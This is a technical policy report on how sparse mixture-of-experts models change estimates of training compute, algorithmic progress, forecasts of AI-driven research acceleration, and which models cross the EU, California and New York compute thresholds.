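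The difference comes from the slopes of the loss curves. In the experiments, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which would raise the advantage by roughly 70% a year, close to the reported 63%. The developer's models move further ahead of the LSTM each year because they are larger. Their advantage over a dense transformer stays the same because Gundlach and colleagues assume that sparsity reduces the compute needed by a constant factor.

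The choice of reference method is separate from the choice between active-operation and dense-equivalent counts. The table uses their figures to show the efficiency factor A for an MoE model with a 2023 training budget under each combination of these choices.

| Reference method | A with active operations | A with dense equivalents | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3,360 | 1,680 | 63% under both counts |
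| Dense transformer | 2 | 1 | None under either count |

Moving the sparse saving from A to C halves A but does not change its growth rate, so for this series of models the reference method affects the estimate of progress far more than the convention does. The figure of 63% annual progress measures the transformer's advantage over a design that developers have largely abandoned. It is correct for that reference, but a developer who already uses transformers has gained nothing from new methods.

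The rate of zero depends on the sparse multiplier staying at 2. The experiments of Tian and colleagues suggest that the multiplier grows with compute. Under their law, it would rise by about 15% a year if compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Measured against a dense transformer, the developer's models would then show 15% annual progress if A contains the sparse saving and none if C contains it, though the developer would have discovered nothing new in either case.

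The Rosetta Stone estimate may contain some growth of this kind. Ho and colleagues took their slope k from dense families and applied it to every model. They warn that new methods might change k as well as b, but they lacked the data to test this. If capability rises about 10% faster with compute for sparse models, as the law of Tian and colleagues implies, then part of the benefit of larger training runs appears as a rise in b. At the same growth in compute, this would add about 15% a year to measured progress, which is small compared with an estimate of 6 times a year.

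### Experiments that use only dense recipes

Experiments published in September 2026 compared improvements in models with improvements in data. The researchers trained combinations of seven openly published model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and seven public text collections, both spanning 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the change in recipes was worth a factor of 3.7 in compute, and the change in data a factor of 12.

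The recipes appear to include no sparse models. GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both dense, and the innovations that the researchers list between them include better optimizers, position encodings and normalization, but not mixture of experts. They also calculated compute as 6ND with a single parameter count, which is enough only for dense models. Neither the compute figures nor the efficiency gain therefore includes savings from sparsity.

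The researchers mention MoE when they discuss what their experiments could not capture. They argue that many model improvements, including MoE, contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible. But sparse models also save operations in runs of a fixed size, and a comparison of compute efficiency should include that saving.

Including sparsity could change the main finding. Tian and colleagues' scaling law gives a multiplier of about 3.6 at 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with small experts and one in 32 experts active. If this saving multiplied fully with the others, the gain from better models would rise from 3.7 to about 13, slightly more than the gain from better data. The true figure may be lower, because the multiplier is based on loss, while the experiments measured benchmark scores. The gains also overlap. Measured separately, they multiply to 44, but replacing both the 2019 recipe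 and data with those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year.

An analyst who combines the factor of 3.7 with counts of the active operations in recent sparse models therefore leaves the saving from sparsity out of both C and A.

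## How the convention changes forecasts

Forecasters usually extend the two factors of effective compute separately. They project training compute, C, from spending, chip production and electricity supply, and they project efficiency, A, from its past rate of improvement. If C grows by a factor g_C each year and A by a factor g_A, effective compute after t years is

E = C₀A₀ × (g_C × g_A)^t.

The formula assumes that whatever drove past growth can continue to drive it. But a developer can switch from dense to sparse models only once, and after that the saving grows only if the models become sparser or sparsity becomes more valuable. A growth rate measured during the switch is therefore too high for the years after it, whether the analyst recorded the saving in C or in A.

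### An illustrative example

Suppose, for illustration, that for three years training compute has grown 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold a year, and that the efficiency gain includes a sixfold saving from a move to sparse models. Efficiency has risen 3³ = 27-fold in total. Without the move, it would have risen 27/6 = 4.5-fold, or about 1.65-fold a year.

Under an active-operation count, compute (C) grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency (A) grows 3-fold. A dense-equivalent count moves the factor of 6 from A to C, so C grows 64 × 6 = 384-fold over three years, or about 7.3-fold a year. Effective compute, the product of C and A, grows 12-fold a year under both counts because moving a factor from one to the other does not change their product.

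| Count | Growth of C per year | Growth of A per year | Next three years if both trends continue | Next three years if sparsity adds nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active operations | 4 | 3 | 1,728-fold | 288-fold |
| Dense equivalents | 7.3 | 1.65 | 1,728-fold | 288-fold |

The lower forecast is the 64-fold growth in operations times the 4.5-fold gain from other methods. At that rate, effective compute takes almost four years to grow 1,728-fold, nearly a year longer than in the higher forecast.

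The mistake is easier to notice when C is counted as growing 7.3-fold a year, because that is faster than the growth in chips. A forecaster who projects C from chip production will use 4 instead, combine it with 1.65 and get 288 without thinking about sparsity. If C counts active operations, it agrees with the chip data, and the forecaster has no similar reason to question the threefold growth in A. But the forecaster who reached 288 from chip data was right by luck. If developers had doubled the sparse saving again, the right answer would have been 576, and the forecaster could not have learned that from the chip data.

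A safer method gives sparsity a factor of its own:

E = C × m × A_other,

where C counts active operations, m is the sparse multiplier and A_other covers all other improvements. The forecaster then chooses a plausible final value for m instead of a growth rate. If m stays at 6, the three-year forecast is 288. If it rises to 12, the forecast is 576. To get 1,728, m would have to reach 36.

### One-off and recurring gains

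A critic can object that every innovation is a one-off, so removing them all would leave no trend to forecast from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of past progress to a few large changes, such as the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. On this view, the trend in A measures how often new innovations arrive, and a forecast that excludes past gains from sparsity without allowing for a later innovation to replace them will be too low.

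The objection is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on how common gains of this size are. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies find many multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. A sixfold gain is near the rare end of that range. If one arrives every nine years on average, the long-run rate from such gains is 1.22-fold a year, but the rate estimated from a three-year record that happens to contain one is 1.82-fold. At 1.22-fold a year, the forecast in the example is about 520, closer to 288 than to 1,728.

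One-off gains can also occur in compute. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The LessWrong writer gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks OpenAI was probably catching up. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining (the main training run) for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once, and quickly enlarged its runs with computing power it already had.

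If that is right, neither source of the acceleration can continue at the same rate, because a company can start using a stock of unused research or chips only once. The average fall over the four years, about 0.05 a year, would then be a better guide than the recent slope. gw offers this as the default explanation rather than an established one, and a few months of data can't rule out a lasting change.

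### How far activation ratios have fallen

How much further m can rise depends partly on how sparse models already are. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) lists the designs of nine open-weight models, and the percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share of parameters active | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
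| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 |
| Grok-1 | 2024 | 314 billion | 79 billion | 25% | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% | 6 of 160 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 8 of 128 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% | 1 of 128 |
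| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 4 of 128 |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | 80 billion | 3 billion | 3.8% | 10 of 512 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 billion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 |

Between early 2024 and 2025, the share of experts that each token uses fell from a quarter to about 2% in the sparser designs. Under the law that Tian and colleagues fitted for the sparse multiplier m, going from 25% to 2.1% raises m about fivefold at DeepSeek-V3's training compute and with small experts. Halving the share again, to about 1%, multiplies m by only 1.3. Even a share of zero, which no working model could have, would multiply it by 2.

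Under the law, m also grows with compute. If compute rises 64-fold, as in the example above, extra scale and extra sparsity could together add at most a factor of 3.5, well short of a second sixfold gain. The law comes from much smaller training runs, so 3.5 is a rough figure, but it suggests that forecasters should not expect the gain from the recent fall in activation ratios to repeat.

Very large numbers of experts also increase the router's computation, because it has to score each one. Wong and colleagues reduce this computation by first compressing each token's vector to a few numbers. Compressing a vector of 2,048 numbers to 16, for example, lets the router score about 128 times as many experts with the same amount of arithmetic.

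They tested a smaller increase, from 256 experts to 1,792, while holding the operations per token roughly fixed. After a billion training tokens, perplexity fell only from 24.26 to 24.13, and each training step took 26% longer. That is very little training, and in longer runs the extra experts improved answers to factual questions but left reasoning about the same. The test suggests that new methods can raise the limits on sparsity, but that the next sevenfold increase in experts is worth much less than the first.

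### A forecast with a separate term for sparsity

In 2026, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, published a forecast of the size of the largest models from 2023 to 2031. He projects compute, sparsity and the supply of text separately.

He estimates compute from the electrical power of the data centres that AI companies are likely to have, assuming three months of training at 40% utilisation. This gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028, a 15-fold increase.

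In his forecast, the memory of the chips that serve the model to users limits how sparse it can be. To generate text at an acceptable speed, the chips must read through the parameters many times a second, which limits the model's size. In 2027 the limit is about 83 trillion parameters. An optimally sized model with one parameter in 30 active would need 96 trillion, so he keeps the ratio at one in eight. New server racks raise the limit to 442 trillion in 2028, and he then switches to one in 30. From the isoFLOP curves of Abnar and colleagues, he takes multipliers of 3 for one in eight and 6 for one in 30, so the switch doubles effective compute. Together with the growth in operations, this makes effective compute grow 30-fold.

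Finally, Nesov accounts for the shortage of text. A sparser model does best with more tokens per active parameter, and the 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion distinct tokens exist, which is too few by a factor of 4.5. He splits this factor evenly between model size and repetition, making the model √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times larger than the ideal and training it on the text 2.1 times. He guesses that the shortage cuts the 30-fold growth to about 20-fold.

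| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Share of parameters active | 1 in 8 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 |
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Passes over the text | 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Growth in effective compute since the previous column | – | about 20-fold | about 7-fold |

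From 2028 to 2031, compute grows another 11-fold, but sparsity stays the same and text becomes scarcer. Nesov expects the improvement on a logarithmic scale to be about 1.5 times smaller than in the two years before, which implies about 7-fold growth. If he had treated the doubling from sparsity as a trend of 1.41-fold a year, he would have added a factor of 2.8 for those three years, even though he expects models to get no sparser.

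The factor of 2 is the least well supported number in the sparsity term, because it comes from experiments at about 10²⁰ FLOP and the forecast applies it at 10²⁸. Tian and colleagues' law gives a factor of about 1.7 for the same switch at 10²⁰ and 3.3 at 2 × 10²⁸. But operations account for about 80% of the 30-fold growth on a logarithmic scale, so even a large error in the sparsity term would not change the forecast much.

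Nesov also disagrees with that law about where the limit lies. He reads the isoFLOP curves as showing that ever greater sparsity would keep helping if text were unlimited, so in his forecast the limits come from memory and text. Greater sparsity worsens the text shortage. A less sparse 2028 model, with one parameter in eight active, would need about 630 trillion tokens instead of 900 trillion, and the shortfall would be 3.2-fold instead of 4.5-fold. Part of the doubling from sparsity therefore compensates for missing text that a denser model would not have needed.

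### Overestimates of training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

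Overestimating compute has the same effect as using a dense-equivalent count, because it moves a factor from A to C. Suppose outsiders estimated C correctly in 2023 but put it four times too high in 2026. They would overstate the annual growth of C by a factor of 1.59 and understate that of A by the same factor. If they had estimated 6-fold annual progress in efficiency, correcting the compute figures would raise that estimate to about 9.5-fold.

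Whether algorithmic progress "dominates" can depend on the convention. A hypothetical company's effective compute rose 100-fold, with 5-fold growth in operations and a 20-fold gain from better methods, including a sixfold saving from sparsity. If compute is counted in active operations, methods account for 65% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If it is counted in dense equivalents, compute grew 30-fold and methods improved 3.3-fold, so methods account for 26%. Kaplan's threshold of 10²⁶ is a number of training operations, so any saving from sparsity in those models counts as algorithmic progress in his comparison.

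Nesov has since lowered his estimates. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread about the announcement, he cut his figure for the next large pretraining run, in 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁷. He now thinks Anthropic trained in a 16-bit format instead of an 8-bit one, which could explain a factor of 2. He also supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas he had forecast 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the year's largest models. Both figures fell by about the same factor, so the growth between them is nearly unchanged.

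The data term changes more. Nesov has lowered his estimate of the best number of tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60 for a model with one in eight parameters active. With the lower compute figure, the 2027 model would need about 120 trillion tokens instead of 350 trillion. That is within his assumed supply of 200 trillion, so the shortage he had expected in 2027 disappears.

He also guesses that other new methods, available since Fable 5.0's pretraining, multiply effective compute by about 3. That is more than the doubling he expected from sparsity by 2028. His original forecast had no term for such methods, though he warned that algorithmic advances could come at any time. Giving sparsity its own term removes one source of error, but the forecaster still needs to estimate A_other, because leaving it at 1 is also a mistake.

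### Forecasts of self-accelerating AI research

The largest effect of these choices may be on forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario AI systems take over AI research and improve the software, the better systems do research faster still, and progress accelerates even though the supply of chips hardly grows. In many models of the scenario, the outcome depends on a number r, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives as

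r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs).

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows as new ideas become harder to find.

How an analyst treats sparsity can move r across that line. Suppose research effort doubles every year. In the example above, efficiency grows 3-fold a year, which is 1.58 doublings, so r is 1.58. If the analyst counts the sparse saving as compute instead, efficiency grows 1.65-fold a year and r is 0.72.

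The lower value is not necessarily better. Researchers had to invent and refine the routing, so an analyst who counts their effort in the denominator should count the resulting gains in the numerator. The analyst should exclude gains that came from larger training runs or more memory, because neither can grow much in the scenario.

Davidson uses MoE to show how larger runs can inflate r. In his hypothetical example, a sparse model is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If developers adopt it early and then increase compute, an analyst who measures the gain at the end will attribute to research a gain that came mostly from scale. In his example, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the 1.26 in Tian and colleagues' law. But his starting value is too low, since the experiments show a gain of 2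 to 6 times at 10²⁰ FLOP.

How much this matters depends on how the analyst measures progress. Davidson supposes a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent gain is a factor of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In his example, this reduces the gain to a factor of 2.5, which lowers r by about a quarter.

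He thinks companies make such comparisons every few months, so little scaling happens in between and the bias is small. This is plausible for sparsity. Under Tian and colleagues' law, tripling compute raises the multiplier by about 12%, and removing that from a yearly gain of 3.3 lowers r by less than a tenth.

The bias is much larger in estimates that cover many years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses results from Gundlach and colleagues to compare two measures of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. Measured with compute growing as it did over that period, the gain is about 21,400-fold, a doubling every 7 months. Measured at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it is 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Using the slower rate would nearly halve r, and even that rate comes mostly from the move to transformers.

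Epoch AI describes one correction that would raise estimates of r and another that would lower them. Many estimates assume that efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and using the best guess of 10-fold from Epoch's newsletter would about double r. But the same estimates credit research with gains that came from scaling up training, which makes r too high. The newsletter's author thinks the net effect is unclear but leans towards an explosion being less likely.

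Fixed compute could also prevent researchers from finding new methods. Josephson argues that the largest advances need a lot of compute to develop and test. On a model with 165 million parameters, three small improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5, while he estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 at large scale. He did not test a full MoE model, but he lists MoE among the advances behind DeepSeek-V3 and says the most important of those advances work best at scale.

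This argument applies poorly to sparsity, because the benefit is visible even in small experiments. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP would take one chip about three days at the speed DeepSeek achieved, and sparse models already save a factor of 2 or more at that budget. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could have discovered the saving, though they could not have made it as large without more compute and memory.

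Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find at larger scales. Forethought points out that if larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, an explosion that began when training runs reached 10³² FLOP might yield many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷ FLOP. Scale-dependence could therefore raise the chance of an explosion, even though it lowers the measured rate of past progress at fixed compute.

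METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, but he still thinks progress could slow later if much of it depends on scaling up training. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

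The remaining saving from sparsity is small compared with the improvements that a software intelligence explosion would require. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute constant and estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year. It assumes that once AI has fully automated software research, efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a physical or theoretical limit. Tian and colleagues' law leaves a factor of 2 for sparser models at fixed compute, which is about a third of an order of magnitude.

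## What legal compute thresholds count

Legal compute thresholds apply only to training compute, so whether a law covers a sparse model can depend entirely on how regulators count its operations. The EU and California thresholds both refer to the computation used in training, which naturally means active operations, but neither rule gives a formula for sparse models.

### The EU threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, one way a general-purpose AI model can count as having "systemic risk" is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total.

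The provider, usually the company that developed the model, then has extra duties. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of these, unless the models pose systemic risk.

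The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to measure compute. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

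The 10²⁵ threshold has not changed. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but none of the changes listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects it, and most concern matters such as later deadlines for high-risk systems. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

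### How the Commission counts operations

Under the guidelines, a provider can estimate training compute from its hardware, by counting chip-hours, or from the model's architecture. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the number of operations per pass, counting a forward pass and its backward pass as one.

For the second method, the European Commission offers a shortcut, C ≈ 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, but limits it to "some dense" language models. The provider of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has to use the general method and calculate the number of operations in a pass, which is about 6 × N_active for each token. The guidelines don't explain this step, and all six of their architecture-based examples use the full parameter count. A provider that overlooked the word "dense" would estimate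 DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eighteen times too high.

A footnote on when a dense model is large enough for the shortcut appears to contain an error. Its test is meant to show when the computation used to compare tokens with one another is small enough to ignore. It requires the number of parameters to be much greater than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. For a context of 128,000 tokens, that is only about 10,700 parameters, which every modern language model far exceeds. The footnote refers to the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, but they compared the context length with the model's width, not its number of parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, trained mostly on short texts, comparing tokens adds about 13% to the computation.

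An addition of that size is within the permitted error. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 therefore allows a true value between 2.3 and 4.3 × 10²⁴, which includes the 3.9 × 10²⁴ calculated from chip-hours. A dense-equivalent count would fall outside that range, even with a sparse multiplier as low as 2. The margin matters most near the threshold, where a provider could correctly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the guidelines for a run that took slightly more than 10²⁵.

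All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. DeepSeek performs many of its multiplications in an 8-bit format, and each still counts as a full operation. The rule also seems to exclude the energy-weighted coefficient that Erben and colleagues suggested for BitNet.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes more than the main training run. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For example, if a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations, and the training of a larger model whose output the provider uses for distillation.

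Providers may also leave out calculations that they repeat to save memory. This exclusion is useful for sparse models, which need a lot of memory. Engineers can free some of it by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Measured chip activity includes this repeated work, so a provider that uses that measurement may need to subtract it.

The guidelines also use training compute for a second, lower threshold. A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. A sparse model can be well above that size and still fall below the threshold. A model with 3 billion total parameters, 0.5 billion of them active, would take 4.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 15 trillion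 tokens, while a dense model of the same total size would take 2.7 × 10²³. But the criterion is only indicative, and a model below it is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

### Advice from the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues are more explicit about sparse models. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it after the guidelines came out. The study is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

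The advice to count only active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, and only non-zero parameters under Nvidia's 2:4 sparsity, agrees with the Commission's general method. A provider can follow it on both points and comply with the guidelines.

One formula in the study's annex could mislead a provider of a sparse model. Directly after the advice on MoE models, it gives

C = (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D.

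This formula is for training in which some parameters are frozen, meaning that training uses them but does not change them. "Active" here refers to the parameters that training changes, not the ones a router selects. Mistakenly applying the formula to DeepSeek-V3 gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twelve times the active-operation count.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that providers use both the hardware and architecture methods and report the harmonic mean. For DeepSeek-V3, the two estimates are 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and their harmonic mean is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, which is more than the Commission's 30% margin. Providers should be able to reduce this difference because they have their own utilisation records.

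The study and the guidelines appear to disagree about MoE models built from existing models. A developer can train several models separately and then use parts of each as experts in a new one. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each in this way. Adding their compute gives 10²⁶ FLOP, but they recommend counting only the largest model's 10²⁵ FLOP, because the combination mostly draws on capabilities that the separate models already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but had seen no evidence that this was common.

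The European Commission instead tells providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights that a new model incorporates. Ordinarily read, this means adding the separate amounts together. Suppose a developer builds an MoE model from eight models that each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The starting figure is 4 × 10²⁴ under the study's advice, which is below the EU threshold, but 3.2 × 10²⁵ under the Commission's guidelines, which is well above it. A provider that followed the study could therefore fail to notify the Commission when it should. If all the experts begin as copies of a single model, the two approaches should give the same figure, because that model was trained only once.

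Sparsity also complicates one of the study's proposals for checking providers' reports. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the provider may have left some out. But a sparse model with a high multiplier could raise the same suspicion even if its provider counted active operations honestly. A regulator would need to know how sparse the model is before drawing conclusions.

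### State thresholds in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a threshold ten times higher. It covers frontier models, which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026.

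Unlike the Commission's annex, the law provides no formulas or error margin. Its wording still favours counting only active operations, because a model's training does not use the operations of experts that never run. The law also refers to integer operations, whereas the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations. A strict reading of the EU threshold might therefore exclude calculations from some low-precision methods, which replace floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic.

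California's threshold determines which companies the law covers as well as which models. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A company that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is therefore a frontier developer even if its other models are below the threshold. The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

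Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the gap when it describes the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The threshold is only 2.6 times the roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. By December 2026, Anthropic described most, but not all, of its models from that year as below 10²⁶ FLOP.

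New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than this many operations, including integer and floating-point operations, if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models distilled from these. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

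A cost test treats sparse models slightly differently from an operation count, because lower chip utilisation raises a sparse model's cost but not its number of operations. The difference would not have mattered for DeepSeek-V3, whose 2.788 million chip-hours would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per hour.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Guidance on sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Floating-point operations, including later training and private synthetic data | General method in non-binding guidelines, but no MoE formula |
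| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | None in the definition |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ and a compute cost above $100 million | Computational operations | None in the definition |

### DeepSeek-V3 under each count

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of count matters in the EU. The table compares the figures calculated earlier with both thresholds. It includes a multiplier of 13, which comes from extrapolating Tian and colleagues' law to a run of this size.

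| Count | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold, 10²⁵ | California and New York, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Chip-hours | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Dense equivalent, m = 3 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Just below | Below |
| Dense equivalent, m = 6 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Dense equivalent, m = 13 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Total parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

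DeepSeek-V3's dense-equivalent count crosses the EU threshold when m is about 3.04. This value is in the middle of the measured range, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether the model exceeds the threshold. The US thresholds don't have this problem for DeepSeek-V3, because m would have to be about 30 to reach them.

Only the first two rows follow the Commission's method. Neither the Act nor the guidelines name a dense reference model or explain how to measure a multiplier. DeepSeek-V3's training compute therefore does not trigger the presumption that it is a model with systemic risk.

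Later training could change a model's position relative to the threshold. The European Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the compute for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, would count toward V3's total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went to post-training. If the other 80% was V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total was about 4.1 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek could train the model on roughly 27 trillion more tokens before it reached 10²⁵. In a dense-equivalent count with m = 3, R1's post-training alone would have taken the total over the threshold, from 9.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

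### Which developers the thresholds cover

Counting only active operations favours developers of sparse models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, although V3's base version scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Both companies released their models before the EU duties began in August 2025, so they have until August 2027 to comply with any duties that apply to those models. Only Meta's model would then be presumed to pose systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 could also benefit from the open-source exemptions if its licence met the conditions.

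The advantage grows with sparsity. A developer can train a model with 37 billion active parameters on 45 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, whether the model has 37 billion parameters in total or 671 billion. A dense model with 671 billion parameters reaches the threshold after only 2.5 trillion tokens. With m = 6, a developer of sparse models could match a dense model trained with almost 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP while staying below the EU threshold.

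Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to choose designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Developers could use sparsity this way, but it is hard to tell avoidance from ordinary engineering, because they already had a strong reason to use sparse models and were adopting them before the EU duties began.

An active-operation count does track the size of a developer's computing resources. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 10²⁵ operations take about 7.2 million hours on an H800 chip, whether the model is sparse or dense. The cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would need about five months to reach the EU threshold and four years to reach California's. Many companies can afford enough compute to reach the EU threshold, but far fewer can afford enough to reach California's.

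The EU threshold still covers many developers of sparse models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. The developers most likely to fall below it are those with modest clusters and efficient methods, such as DeepSeek in 2024. California's threshold excludes more of the leading models. A hypothetical sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations does not count as a frontier model there, even if m = 6, which makes its dense equivalent 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer would be covered only if it had trained, or started to train, another model above the threshold.

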